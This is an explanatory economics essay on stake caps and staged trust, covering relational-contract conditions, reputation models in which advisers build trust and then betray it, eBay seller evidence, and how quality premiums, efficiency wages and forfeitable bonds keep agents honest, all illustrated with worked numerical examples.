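# Staged trust and stake caps: keeping any one decision worth less than the relationship it could end

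## What does it mean to cap stakes at the value of a relationship?

A client who hires a new financial adviser will often hand over a small part of her savings first, and the rest later if things go well. She cannot follow most of what the adviser does with the money, but she can decide how much he controls at any one time, and she can take her business elsewhere. Economists can say fairly exactly when this precaution works. The adviser must stand to lose more by losing the client than he could gain by cheating her out of the money he currently controls. A *stake cap* is a limit on the size of each decision that keeps this true. If the limit rises after good conduct and falls, possibly to zero, after bad conduct, the arrangement is called *staged trust*.

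Adam Smith explained the honesty of merchants by how often they trade, in a passage from his *Lectures on Jurisprudence* that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025) reproduces. He argued that a dealer who makes perhaps twenty contracts a day would lose more by merely looking like a cheat than he could gain by cheating any one neighbour. People who rarely deal with one another have less to lose, and Smith thought they were more likely to cheat. Game theorists worked out the formal theory in the late 1950s, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, and economists later applied it to trade and employment. In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Telser (1980) stated the general rule that a party stops dealing if and only if the gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of continuing.

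### The basic condition

Economists call the party who relies on a judgment or action the *principal* and the party who supplies it the *agent*. Here the client is the principal and the adviser is the agent, though the agent could also be a supplier, an employee or an AI system. The *stake* of a decision is what the principal can lose on it if the agent betrays her. The *temptation*, written g, is how much more the agent gains from one betrayal than from honest work in the same round.

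The *relationship value*, V, is how much more the agent expects to gain from the next round on if the relationship continues than if it ends. Fahn, MacLeod and Muehlheusser (2023), in *Past and Future Developments in the Economics of Relational Contracts*, subtract whatever the agent could earn after a separation, because an adviser who can replace a lost client the next morning has lost very little.

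The *discount factor*, δ, is the present value to the agent of one unit received next round, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Impatience lowers it, as does any chance that the relationship will end for reasons unrelated to conduct, such as the client moving abroad. The *detection probability*, p, is the chance that a betrayal comes to light and ends the relationship.

Suppose for now that p is 1, so that every betrayal comes to light before the next round, and that the principal then leaves for good. Leaving is her only sanction. (Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, make the same assumption, which keeps courts and fines out of the picture.) Suppose also that she pays each round's fee in advance. An honest agent then has this round's fee plus the relationship value, discounted by one round: fee + δV. An agent who betrays her has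 this round's fee plus the temptation, and nothing afterwards: fee + g. The fee is on both sides and drops out, so honesty is at least as good as betrayal when

g ≤ δV

Suppose an ordinary decision has a stake of 100, and an agent who betrays takes the whole stake. Honest work earns him 10 a round, he can earn nothing elsewhere, and the discount factor δ is 0.95. The value of honest work from the next round on, measured at the start of that round, is V = 10 + 9.5 + 9.025 + ... = 10/(1 − 0.95) = 200. Its value today is 0.95 × 200 = 190, which is the cap.

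| Stake | Honest agent: fee now plus discounted future | Betraying agent: fee now plus stake | Better for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 + 190 = 200 | 10 + 100 = 110 | Honesty |
| 190 | 10 + 190 = 200 | 10 + 190 = 200 | No difference |
| 300 | 10 + 190 = 200 | 10 + 300 = 310 | Betrayal |

The ordinary decision passes with room to spare and the decision of 300 fails. The agent is the same person in both rows, with the same patience and the same fee. (If the client paid the fee only after honest work, a cheat would forfeit this round's 10 as well, and the largest safe stake would rise to 200.)

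Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, derive the same condition from a simple game. One player chooses whether to trust the other. If she refuses, both get 0. If she trusts him, he can honour the trust, which gives each of them 1, or betray it, which gives him 2 and costs her 1. If they play only once, he does better by betraying her, so she refuses. If the game may be repeated and one betrayal ends all trust, he weighs an extra 1 now against 1 in every later round. He then prefers to honour the trust if δ is above one half. The same calculation for the adviser gives a minimum δ of about 0.91 at a stake of 100 and 0.97 at a stake of 300.

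Those two thresholds are close together, which is awkward for the approach. At a discount factor of 0.90, the adviser's V falls to 100 and the cap to 90, so even the ordinary decision fails. At 0.99, the cap is 990. The adviser's alternatives matter as much as patience. An adviser who could earn 6 a round elsewhere as soon as the client left would lose only 4 a round, and the cap would be 76. Few clients know precisely how patient their adviser is or what the adviser could earn elsewhere. Halac (2012) points out that the value of the relationship limits what the parties can credibly promise each other, and that they may have incomplete information about that value. An adviser who has privately decided to retire after this round has a V of zero, whatever the client believes.

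An end date that both parties know is worse still, at least in theory. In the last round the agent has no future to protect, so the principal should refuse to deal. The round before it then becomes the last one that counts, so the same reasoning applies there, and so on back to the start. Fahn and colleagues also note the long-standing finding that people often cooperate early in games of fixed length anyway. One explanation they cite is that each player thinks the other's preferences may differ from those in the simple theory. So this reasoning predicts behaviour poorly, but a principal who sets a cap by the condition above still needs a relationship without a known last round.

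The temptation can also vary by chance, as in an extension of Gibbons and Henderson's model. An extreme temptation ends cooperation unless the parties can fall back on less of it. If they are patient enough, they can cooperate fully when the temptation is low and partially when it is high. A stake cap is a deliberate version of this fallback, in which the principal chooses how much to put within the agent's reach.

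### The principal's loss and the agent's gain

In the running example, betrayal is theft, so the adviser gains whatever the client loses. In most betrayals, the gain and the loss differ. Malcomson (2010), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, models a purchaser who depends on a supplier for quality. The supplier's temptation is the cost it saves by delivering poor quality. The purchaser's loss is the value of the missing quality, which is a separate quantity in the model and often far larger. For example, a haulier who saves 5 by skipping the service on a refrigerated truck may ruin a cargo worth 1,000.

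The cap applies to what an adviser could gain by betraying a client, which can be much less than the client's stake. Suppose the relationship is worth 190 to the adviser, and a fund manager pays him a commission of 3 for every 100 that the client will lose in a bad fund. The commission reaches 190 only when the stake is above 6,300. A client who never let the adviser handle more than 190 would be holding back far more than the adviser's incentives require.

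The opposite error, treating a decision as safe because the stake is small, is more dangerous. Suppose a rival offers the adviser 400 for details of the client's plans, and the leak would cost the client only 20. The stake is tiny, but the temptation is more than twice the cap. The same can be true of a false signature on a minor document, if the document lets someone else commit a much larger fraud against a third party.

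So the condition limits temptation, and to turn it into a limit on stakes, the principal needs to know how much the agent gains for every unit she loses. If that gain is k, the largest stake that keeps honesty worthwhile is δV/k. Theft has a k of 1 and the commission a k of 0.03. The leak has a k of 20, which would lower the maximum stake to 9.5. k is probably the hardest number in the calculation for the principal to learn, because commissions and bribes come from people she does not deal with.

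### What a cap is for

People who recommend starting small tend to conflate three reasons for it, which rest on quite different assumptions about the agent.

The condition g ≤ δV deters cheating by making honesty the better choice for an agent who cares only about his own gains. It works only if he looks ahead, values later rounds, and believes that the principal will leave if he cheats. The principal must also be worth staying with. Fahn and colleagues impose a matching condition on the employer, who might otherwise gain by breaking her side of the agreement. Because none of this requires good character, Gibbons and Henderson would call the logic "assurance" and keep the word "trust" for something that does not rest on expected consequences. Staged trust is trust in the looser sense used by MacLeod (2006) in *Reputations, Relationships and the Enforcement of Incomplete Contracts*, where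 it means the ability to rely on others to perform, whatever their reasons.

In screening, by contrast, the principal assumes that agents come in different types and wants to find the bad ones while mistakes still do little damage. Malcomson, drawing on a study by Asanuma, describes a practice of this kind among large Japanese manufacturers. Ordinary subcontractors made parts from the purchaser's drawings. Those who had proved responsible could design parts themselves, subject to the purchaser's approval. A supplier usually changed status when a new model came in.

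Screening and deterrence conflict, because a stake low enough to deter every agent a client might meet is also too low to tell them apart. For example, two purely selfish advisers with discount factors of 0.95 and 0.90 have caps of 190 and 90. At a stake of 50 neither cheats, so the client learns nothing about which one she has hired. Economists call this *pooling*, when untrustworthy agents act exactly like trustworthy ones. At a stake of 100 the less patient adviser cheats, and the client learns what he is like but loses 100.

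Capping stakes also limits damage. If the adviser controls 100, the client can lose at most 100. This holds for any adviser, including one who is selfish, malicious, incompetent or indifferent to his own future, but only if the stake is a real ceiling on losses. An adviser who can borrow in the client's name may lose her much more than the account balance, and fifty open decisions of 100 each could lose her 5,000 if they all go wrong together.

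Deterrence and damage limitation will usually give different maximum stakes, because deterrence depends on temptation and damage limitation depends on the stake itself. In the commission example, deterrence alone would permit a stake of 6,300, but a client with savings of 8,000 might reasonably insist on a much lower limit.

### When the principal can check

So far we have assumed that betrayal is discovered before the next round, but that depends on the kind of judgment the agent supplies.

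The principal can check some judgments at once. For example, a client can call the bank to check the account balance her adviser reports. In such cases, the condition holds as derived. If the check is easy and she can make it before she acts, she hardly needs a cap, since she can reject a false answer.

The client can check other decisions only later. An adviser who recommends a ten-year bond may draw his fee for years before anyone learns whether the recommendation was sound, and he can go on giving bad advice in the meantime. Even a short delay can make betrayal profitable. Suppose the client in the running example discovers a betrayal after two rounds instead of one, and the adviser takes 100 now and 100 next round, which together are worth 195 today. He gives up the relationship from the third round on, which is worth 0.95² × 200 = 180.5 today. Since he gains more than he loses, the ordinary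 decision, which passed comfortably before, now fails.

The client also eventually learns the outcome rather than how the agent behaved. MacLeod gives the example of an honest seller who ships fresh fruit carefully, but the truck's air conditioning accidentally fails and the fruit spoils. For some services, such as research, MacLeod treats disappointing results as normal and success as the exception. A client who dismissed her adviser after every bad outcome would shorten the future that an honest adviser could expect, and so reduce the V that is supposed to keep him honest.

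Some judgments are never checked. A client asks an adviser whether to settle a lawsuit or fight it. If she settles, no verdict will show whether the advice was good. An *uncheckable judgment* is one whose correctness the principal cannot establish in time, or at all, with acceptable effort or expense. With imperfect detection, the condition becomes g ≤ δpV, where p is the probability of detection. When p is zero, the right-hand side is zero however much the agent values the relationship, so any positive temptation exceeds it. Screening also fails, because the client has nothing to sort agents by. The limit on each loss still holds, but an adviser who is never caught can take 100 in every round, so the total loss has no limit.

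## Why is a clean record on small matters weak evidence about large ones?

Suppose the client can check every report her adviser makes, and in several years she has never caught him in a lie. She is now thinking of trusting him with a decision worth 300, three times the usual size. In the running example, a purely selfish adviser deals honestly at 100 but steals the 300 when she trusts him with it. An adviser who would never steal, whatever the amount, has the same record, so she can't tell from her years of checking which kind she has.

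*The Economics of Trust and Reputation* (Cabral, 2005) distinguishes trust, which is expecting someone to do something, from reputation, which is believing someone to be something. The record gives her good reason to expect honest work from the adviser at a stake of 100. It is much weaker evidence of what the adviser is like, which she needs to know once the stake is above the cap.

### Friends and enemies

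Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) gave this problem its standard form. A client depends on an adviser whose motives she does not know. He may be a friend, who wants what she wants, or an enemy, who gains when she loses. In each round he learns a fact she needs and reports to her. She acts on the report, then finds out whether it was true. Some rounds matter much more than others.

A friend always tells the decision-maker the truth. An enemy wants to mislead her, but a single lie reveals that he isn't a friend, and she ignores him from then on. So he tells the truth while little is at stake, which makes her more willing to believe him, and then does what Sobel calls cashing in on his reputation by lying about a decision important enough to be worth the exposure.

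Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, use a version of the game simple enough to work through by hand. The fact is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. The client chooses any number from 0 to 1 and loses the square of the distance between her choice and the truth, multiplied by the weight of the round. The enemy gains whatever she loses. If she fully believes a lie, she loses the full weight. If she ignores the adviser, she chooses one half and loses a quarter of the weight.

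Suppose that 10% of advisers are enemies, and that every enemy plans to tell the truth on a small decision of weight 1 and then lie on a large one of weight w.

- On the small decision the client believes the report, and the enemy gains nothing.
- On the large one she knows that a tenth of reports will be lies, so she stops a tenth short of what the adviser tells her. A lie then gains the enemy 0.9² = 0.81 times w.
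- An enemy who lied on the small decision instead would gain 1 at once. She would ignore him afterwards, which would leave him 0.25 times w on the large one.

Waiting is better for him if 0.81w is more than 1 + 0.25w, which means w is above about 1.8. So a large decision less than twice as important as the small one can be enough to make every enemy behave like a friend until it arrives.

If a hundred small decisions come before the large one, the same calculation instead gives a w of about 46. Each time the client believes a true report, an enemy gives up the quarter he would have had by leaving her in ignorance, and over a hundred rounds these losses add up. But a longer record protects her only against someone who dislikes helping her. The selfish adviser in the running example has no such loss, since he earns 10 a round while he waits.

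If most advisers were enemies and all of them saved their lies for the large decision, the client would have no reason to believe anyone when it came, so some enemies would do better by lying early. In the version Ettinger and Jehiel tested, 80% of advisers are enemies and the fifth round counts five times as much as any other. In equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, only about 14% of enemies wait until the fifth round to lie.

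### What can a client learn from a hundred true reports?

Under Bayes' rule, the client updates the odds that the adviser is an enemy by multiplying them by the chance that an enemy would have produced this record, divided by the chance that a friend would have. If friends always tell the truth, the second chance is 1, so the update depends only on how enemies behave on small matters. The table starts from a 10% chance that the adviser is an enemy.

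| Enemies' conduct on small reports | Chance that an enemy makes 100 true reports | Chance that this adviser is an enemy, after 100 true reports |
|---|---|---|
| All tell the truth every time | 100% | 10% |
| Half tell the truth every time, half lie 5% of the time | 50.3% | 5.3% |
| All lie 5% of the time | 0.6% | 0.07% |

In the top row, enemies report the same way friends do, so the client learns nothing from a hundred reports about which one she is dealing with. In the bottom row, the chance that she is dealing with an enemy is about 1 in 1,500 after the same hundred reports.

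The middle row is probably closest to the position of a real client, who doesn't know whether her enemies are patient or careless. A hundred true reports rule out nearly all of the careless enemies but none of the patient ones. Another nine hundred would lower the figure only from 5.29% to 5.26%. More than 99% of the enemies who remain after the first hundred are patient, and patient enemies are the most likely to be waiting for something big.

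The strength of a clean record as evidence therefore depends on how many of the reports would have tempted an enemy to lie. One report on which half of all enemies would have lied lowers the chance to 5.3%, as much as all hundred reports in the middle row do. Such a report need not involve a large stake. An adviser who turned down 400 for a leak that would have cost the client only 20 has passed a severe test on a minor matter. Unfortunately, the client will rarely hear about the offers he refused.

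A lie on a small matter is much stronger evidence than a true report, because friends and patient enemies both avoid such lies. A clean record is good evidence of skill, because an adviser who cannot forecast interest rates cannot imitate one who can, but even a hundred correct forecasts don't show whom he will use that skill to help.

### Do people become more careful when the stakes rise?

Ettinger and Jehiel ran their game in Paris with 417 subjects, mostly undergraduates. In the standard sessions, ten people played clients, and their advisers were eight people playing enemies and two computers playing friends. Each pairing lasted twenty rounds. The clients knew that one adviser in five was a computer that always told the truth, and that the human advisers lied about half the time overall. Nobody told them that the human advisers profited from their mistakes.

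About 28% of the human advisers told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth, twice the equilibrium share. They earned an average of 361 points over the first five rounds, compared with 292 for those who had lied sooner.

In 212 of the 500 pairings in the standard sessions, the client reached the fifth round without having seen a lie. The adviser was a computer in 100 of these pairings and an enemy in the other 112, so four true reports had lowered the chance of an enemy from 80% to about 53%. Nearly all of these enemies lied in the fifth round, when the report mattered most, so a report from an adviser with a perfect record was about as likely to be false as true. Yet 57% of these clients followed the adviser more closely in the fifth round than they had before. Another 24% had been growing more trusting but pulled back in the fifth round, and their expected earnings were higher,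 at 695 points against 615.

Ettinger and Jehiel think that most clients knew human advisers lied half the time on average, assumed that this rate held in every round, and so took four true reports as strong evidence that the adviser was a computer. When the experimenters told clients what the human advisers stood to gain, waiting still earned advisers more in the first two plays of the game, but by the third it had no clear advantage. This suggests that people can learn to spot the trick after several encounters if they know the other side's motives, but a client choosing an adviser for her life savings may get only one try. The experiment cannot show how common such advisers are, because the experimenters assigned the role of enemy and required each human adviser to send between nine and eleven false reports.

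Axelrod (1979), in *The rational timing of surprise*, had raised a similar worry about governments, using cases such as double agents and cracked codes. Using such a resource risks revealing it, so its owner has a reason to save it for an important occasion. He warned that leaders may be overconfident in predicting their opponents just when the stakes get large. He also thought better observation might increase the scope for deception, perhaps because a closely watched record is more convincing.

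### When honest advisers make mistakes

So far one lie has been enough to expose an enemy, because friends are never wrong. Bénabou and Laroque (1992) dropped that assumption in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*. They studied people, such as company insiders and financial journalists, who can move a price with an announcement and profit by trading against anyone who believes it. Their private information is good but imperfect, so an honest announcement sometimes turns out to be false. The public therefore cannot tell whether a false announcement was a lie or a mistake.

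An enemy can hide occasional lies among the errors an honest adviser would make. Suppose an honest adviser is right 80% of the time. An enemy with the same information who reverses one report in ten is right 74% of the time. If the client starts with a 10% suspicion that her adviser is an enemy, one wrong report raises it to 12.6%, whereas in Sobel's game it would rise to 100%. If the enemy lies in ten of a hundred reports and is wrong in 26 overall, which is typical for him, her suspicion rises to only about 24%.

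Bénabou and Laroque found that opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly without anyone ever fully finding them out. An insider who has lost some credibility can regain it with a run of honest announcements. They suggested restricting trading by insiders, which reduces the temptation to manipulate prices and does not depend on the public learning who is honest.

### When every adviser is tempted

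Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarise the models of Sobel and of Bénabou and Laroque as ones in which an adviser builds trust and then exploits it, which destroys trust thereafter. Both models include some advisers who are honest whatever happens, and enemies copy their conduct. Pei (2020), in *Trust and Betrayals*, asked what happens when there are no such people.

In his model, a patient seller meets a series of buyers, each of whom buys at most once and can see how every earlier sale turned out. Good quality costs every seller something, so every seller would gain today by cutting corners. Sellers differ only in the size of that cost, which buyers cannot observe. A buyer who gains 10 from a good product and loses 30 on a bad one is willing to buy if he thinks the chance of good quality is at least 75%.

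Pei studied the equilibria that are best for sellers. In the long run, with the numbers above, every type of seller except those with the very lowest and very highest costs supplies good quality in about 75% of sales, just enough to make buying worthwhile. The lowest-cost seller does so at least that often, and the highest-cost seller at most that often. No seller keeps to a fixed mixture of good and poor quality, because each at times strictly prefers good quality or strictly prefers to cheat. In the equilibria that Pei constructs, even the best seller sometimes supplies poor quality while buyers are still learning, which lets worse sellers rebuild their reputations after cheating.

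These are the best outcomes for sellers, and Pei notes that the model also has equilibria in which the seller gets nothing. Still, the result changes what a client can learn from a record. In Sobel's game, she is trying to find out whether her adviser is a friend. No adviser in Pei's game is a friend in that sense, so a good record can show at most that her adviser gives up relatively little by being honest.

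Some models go further and make a very good reputation a reason for worry. *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) considers a sender, such as a health agency, that wants the public to take precautions whether or not the risk is high. The public thinks the agency may follow a fixed and fairly honest rule. When this belief is very strong, an agency that in fact acts strategically raises a false alarm whenever the risk is low, and the public obeys. The agency has no reason to keep building its reputation, because more credibility would add little. At lower levels of reputation it sometimes tells the truth, and in nearly all of the paper's computations it does so less often as its reputation improves. The paper mentions Volkswagen's emissions scandal as anecdotal evidence, but a company that cheats at the height of its popularity may also have been cheating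 on the way up.

### Sellers leaving eBay

Online markets can show whether people exploit their reputations outside the laboratory. On eBay in the early 2000s, buyers graded sellers as positive, neutral or negative, and anyone could read a seller's full history. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, used these histories to follow sellers over time and found that, just before leaving the site, sellers received more negative feedback than their lifetime average. Sellers with worse reputations were also more likely to leave.

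In the working version of their paper, Cabral and Hortaçsu (2006) sampled 819 sellers of coins, IBM laptops and Beanie Babies between October 2002 and March 2003. The average seller had 1,625 positive grades and 4.9 negative ones, and the median seller had one negative.

The pattern before exit would fit sellers who plan to leave and stop caring about their customers, like an adviser who has secretly decided to retire. But bad luck could produce it too. A seller's sales had been growing at 5% a week but shrank by 8% a week after the first negative grade, and a seller who got a few undeserved bad grades might well give up. Cabral and Hortaçsu's own explanation lies between the two. A seller with a perfect record works hard to protect it, and once it is lost, a less committed seller makes less effort because there is less to protect. This fits their finding that later negatives arrived 25%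 faster than the first. In this account the damage to reputation comes before the worse conduct, whereas in Sobel's it comes after. So the eBay data are good evidence that conduct depends on what a seller still has to lose, but only suggestive evidence of planned betrayal.

The feedback system also gave a grade the same weight whether the sale was a toy or a laptop, though the toys in the sample sold for about $11 and the laptops for about $580. eBay typically kept the prices of past sales for only 90 days, so buyers could not tell how much money had been at risk in older sales. Many sellers had also begun as buyers, and the grades they received as buyers went on the same profile. Paying promptly for cheap toys is weak evidence that someone will ship a laptop after receiving the money.

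### Why small matters can still be informative

Many dishonest people are less calculating than the argument so far assumes. They are impatient or careless, and they get caught on small matters. In the Paris experiment, about 72% of the human advisers lied before the fifth round, although those who waited earned more. A client who dismissed each adviser at the first lie would have removed most of those working against her before the important decision.

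Character also matters. Ettinger and Jehiel note that people in earlier experiments told the truth more often than a purely selfish person would, which suggests that some of them dislike lying in itself. An adviser who is honest for that reason will probably be honest about larger things too, at least up to a point. Habit has a similar effect. Few people calculate the gain from every lie, and someone who shades the truth whenever it is convenient will find it hard to stop for five years while he waits for a better opportunity. It is harder still if he cannot tell which decisions are important, because he does not know when to behave well. A client can also make a record more informative by raising the stakes in steps that tempt some agents before others.

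The strength of these replies depends on how many people would betray at the large stake but not at the small one. Suppose 10 of every 100 advisers would steal 300. If 8 of those 10 would also steal 100, then only 2 of the 92 advisers who pass the smaller test are thieves, or about 2%. If only 1 of the 10 would steal 100, then 9 of the 99 who pass are thieves, or about 9%, which is barely below the original 10%. A low stake cap pushes the client towards the second case, because it deters thieves who would have revealed themselves at a higher stake.

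## How can pay or a forfeitable deposit make honesty worth more than betrayal?

A client who cannot tell what her adviser is like can still give him more to lose. A stake cap limits the temptation to cheat, which is the left-hand side of the condition g ≤ δpV. She can also raise the right-hand side by paying him more than he could earn elsewhere, or by holding a deposit that he forfeits if she catches him cheating. With enough of either, she could trust a purely selfish adviser with a much larger decision.

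Paying for trust is an old idea. In a passage that Klein and Leffler quote, Adam Smith observed that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than many workmen of equal or greater skill because they were entrusted with precious metals. He applied the same reasoning to physicians and lawyers.

### Why a competitive price invites cheating

Competition normally pushes the price of a good down to what it costs to make. Klein and Leffler pointed out that this hurts buyers who cannot judge quality until after they have paid. A firm whose price only covers the cost of good work makes no profit on future sales, so it loses nothing when its customers leave. It can gain at once by charging the same price for the worst goods that will pass a buyer's inspection. In their model, the firm does better by cheating even though every buyer hears about it by the next round and never comes back. Buyers who understand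 this will pay only for the minimum quality, so nobody makes the better product, even if people would have paid what it costs.

Paying an agent more than honest work costs him gives him something to lose by cheating. The *quality premium*, π, is his pay above that cost, which includes whatever he could earn elsewhere. The adviser in the running example earns a premium of 10 each round. The premiums from the next round on are worth 20π to him when that round begins, or 19π today. If the client is sure to discover a theft of 100, he stays honest as long as 19π is at least 100, which requires a premium of about 5.3 a round. If she would discover only one theft in ten, the condition becomes 1.9π ≥ 100, and the required premium rises to 52.6. She would then be spending more than half the stake every round to protect it, and might well prefer to make the decision herself.

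For a firm with many customers, a higher price also makes cheating more profitable, because the firm can sell more bad goods at that price before anyone finds out. Klein and Leffler show that, at an interest rate of 5%, some premium will still keep the firm honest as long as it cannot cheat by increasing its output by more than twenty times what it would have sold honestly. Few manufacturers could expand that much, but an issuer of money could, because another banknote costs almost nothing to print. Klein and Leffler offer this as a reason why governments usually supply money. An adviser who could sign up fifty new clients in the week he decides to cheat would be in a similar position.

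Even if a sufficient premium exists, buyers may not think it worth paying. Klein and Leffler compare it to "protection money". A buyer who can make do with two cheap shirts instead of one good one has little reason to pay it, but she has more reason when buying medicine. In figures they cite from 1978, generics had 7% of the ordinary aspirin market but only 1% of the children's aspirin market. This fits the theory, though anxious parents might also choose a familiar name out of habit.

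### Where the profit goes

If honest firms earn more than their costs, other firms will want to enter the market. A newcomer cannot win customers by charging less, because buyers would take the low price as a sign that it planned to cheat. Klein and Leffler argue that firms instead compete by spending on things that become worthless if the firm loses its good name, such as a logo, an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. For example, a firm might spend 100 on a sign that nobody else could use and then earn a premium of 5.3 a round. At a discount factor of 0.95, this is an ordinary return on 100, so the firm makes no excess profit, but it still has 100 to lose by cheating.

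They explain much advertising in the same way. A celebrity who has never used the product can still reassure buyers, who know that she is expensive and that the firm can recover her fee only through future sales. A franchise chain can create a similar stake by owning the land, so that the franchisee loses the fixtures he has paid for if the chain ends the contract.

In Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980, revised 1983), the seller's investment is his reputation. A new seller cannot charge for quality that nobody has yet seen from him. To earn a good reputation, he has to supply good work in the first round at the price of bad work. If good work costs him 100 more than the worst work he could get away with, he loses 100 in the first round and charges a premium from the second round on.

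If the premium were too low, an established seller would do better by cutting quality and saving 100 at once. If it were too high, newcomers would find the initial loss worth taking and would crowd into the market. Only one premium avoids both problems, and it equals the interest rate multiplied by the saving from cheating. A discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to an interest rate of about 5.26%, which gives the same 5.3 as before. At the start, these future premiums are worth exactly 100, so they repay the loss on the first job and leave nothing over. (If bad work comes to light only one time in ten, Shapiro's formula divides the interest rate by 0.1, and the premium is again 52.6.)

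An honest adviser may not be overpaid across the whole relationship, because the client pays him less than his work is worth at first and more later. But he must be able to afford the early loss and believe that she will keep paying the premium once he has earned it.

Shapiro also found that a minimum quality standard lowers the premium. If good work costs 100 and the law forces even a cheat to spend 40, cheating saves him only 60, and the premium falls to about 3.2. The standard hurts buyers who wanted the cheap version, and Shapiro weighs this harm against the benefit to other buyers. A client can get some of that benefit without a law, because each part of the job she can check herself leaves less to gain from cheating.

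### Can the client tell whether the premium is large enough?

The premium is the adviser's fee minus his costs, and a client usually sees only the fee. Rasmusen and Perri (2001) object in *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality* that Klein and Leffler's argument relies on buyers knowing what good work costs.

Suppose two suppliers both charge 110 and could do worthless work for nothing. Good work costs the first supplier 100 and the second 108. The first earns 10 a round by honest work, which is worth 190 from the next round on, so he has no reason to cheat to save 100. The second earns 2 a round, which is worth only 38, less than the 108 he can save by cheating. A buyer cannot tell which supplier she has found. A price of 113.7 would keep both honest, but to choose it she would have to know the second supplier's costs, and she would pay the first more than twice the premium he needs.

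Klein and Leffler suggested that conspicuous spending could show buyers which suppliers plan to stay, and Rasmusen and Perri worked out when it does. If the price is 105.3, the least that keeps the better supplier honest, a cheat can take in 105.3 before his customers find out. A newcomer who visibly spends that much on his shop would make nothing by cheating for one round and leaving, so buyers can infer that he plans to stay. The better supplier earns the money back over many years of honest sales. This works only if bad suppliers can't produce bad work for less than better suppliers can, since otherwise they can afford the shop too. That seems a real danger with advice, because making up a report costs less than doing a little careless research.

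Rasmusen and Perri also show that a high enough price does not by itself ensure good work. If buyers expect poor quality whatever the price, they stay away, and a firm without future customers has no reason to do good work, so the buyers' expectation is correct.

### Premiums in wages and salaries

Labour economists call the same kind of premium an *efficiency wage*. In the best-known model, published by Shapiro and Stiglitz in 1984, employers cannot watch everyone all the time, and they sack the workers they catch shirking. A worker who could immediately find an equally good job would lose nothing by being sacked, so employers pay more than they need to fill their vacancies. When all employers do this, wages rise above the level at which everyone who wants a job can find one. *Do Deferred Wages Dominate Involuntary Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device?* (Akerlof and Katz, 1986) describes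 both the high wages and the resulting unemployment as part of what keeps workers honest.

Becker and Stigler's *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974) had already applied the idea to police officers and other officials who might take bribes. Olken's *Corruption Lecture* gives a one-period version. An official who takes a bribe keeps both the bribe and his salary unless he is caught, in which case he loses both and has to take an ordinary job. If the bribe is 100 and the chance of detection is 10%, the expected value of the bribe is 90, so he stays honest only if his salary is at least 900 more than he could earn elsewhere. Becker and Stigler proposed recovering this extra pay by selling him the job for the same amount. He then earns no more than the market wage overall, but he gets his entry fee back only if he keeps the job.

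Olken also describes a test of the theory by Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), who studied the prices that hospitals in Buenos Aires paid for identical supplies. When the city cracked down on corruption in 1996, prices fell by about 15%, then rose by 5 percentage points once auditing became less intense. Hospitals that paid their purchasing officers well relative to what the officers could have earned elsewhere got lower prices, but only in this later phase. This roughly fits the theory, because before the crackdown an officer had little chance of losing a good salary by cheating, and at its height the fear of an audit was probably enough to deter cheating at any salary. But the salaries were not assigned at random, so the better-paid officers may have differed in other ways.

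Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2008), also discussed in Olken's lecture, studied an Indian employment programme in which officials stole by adding fictitious workers to the rolls. As stealing from projects that paid by the day became more valuable, officials stole less from those that paid by the piece, apparently to protect their chance to steal later. An agent can therefore value a relationship for what he still hopes to steal from it. He is choosing when to steal, but a client who saw only his current good behaviour could easily attribute it to his salary.

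### What a deposit adds

Carmichael (1985) raised an objection to Shapiro and Stiglitz's model that, according to Akerlof and Katz, most economists regard as the most important. If a job pays more than workers could get elsewhere, unemployed people should be willing to pay for it. The employer could charge them a fee or ask for a bond, and take back the whole premium without weakening the incentive to work. The job would then be worth no more to workers than the alternatives, and nobody would be unemployed against their will.

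A *bond* is wealth that an agent deposits, or builds up, and forfeits if the principal catches him betraying her. Suppose the adviser still earns 10 a round and the client would discover one theft in ten. Without a bond, he expects to lose 0.1 × 190 = 19 by stealing 100, so he steals. If he has deposited B, he expects to lose 0.1 × (190 + B), which reaches 100 when B is 810. The client pays him interest on the deposit, so an honest adviser loses nothing by leaving it with her.

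| What keeps the adviser from stealing 100 | Every theft discovered (p = 1) | One theft in ten discovered (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Premium only | 5.3 a round | 52.6 a round |
| Bond only | 100 | 1,000 |
| Premium of 10 a round plus a bond | No bond needed | Bond of 810 |

A premium of 52.6 a round, counted from the next round on, is worth 1,000 today, so the adviser has as much to lose as he would with a bond of 1,000. In theory, the bond is much cheaper for the client, because the adviser puts it up himself and recovers it when he leaves, whereas she pays the premium for as long as the relationship lasts and never gets it back.

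Bonds also deter some advisers whom a premium cannot. An adviser with a discount factor of 0.90 needs a premium of 11.1 a round even if the client discovers every theft, but a bond of 100 will stop him if she can confiscate it promptly. If he has secretly decided to retire, he no longer cares about next year's pay, but he still wants his bond back. The client has to hold it long enough for a theft in his last round to come to light.

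### Building the deposit out of wages

An employer might get the effect of a bond without asking workers for cash, by paying them less than they produce at first and more later. Lazear described this kind of pay in 1979 and 1981, and used it to explain mandatory retirement. An older worker earns more than he produces, so he has a lot to lose if he loses his job, but he may also want to stay when it would be better if he left. In *Pensions as Severance Pay*, Lazear suggests that an employer can encourage him to leave by offering a pension that is worth less the later he retires.

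Deferred pay usually can't replace a bond completely, though some economists thought it could. Akerlof and Katz (1989) showed why in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*. They treat the withheld pay as a trust fund that the firm keeps for the worker and confiscates if it catches him shirking. To deter him, the fund must contain at least the temptation divided by the probability of detection, which is 100/0.1 = 1,000 in the example. A worker who deposits 1,000 on his first day has that much to lose from the start, but with deferred pay the fund starts empty, so he cheats at first.

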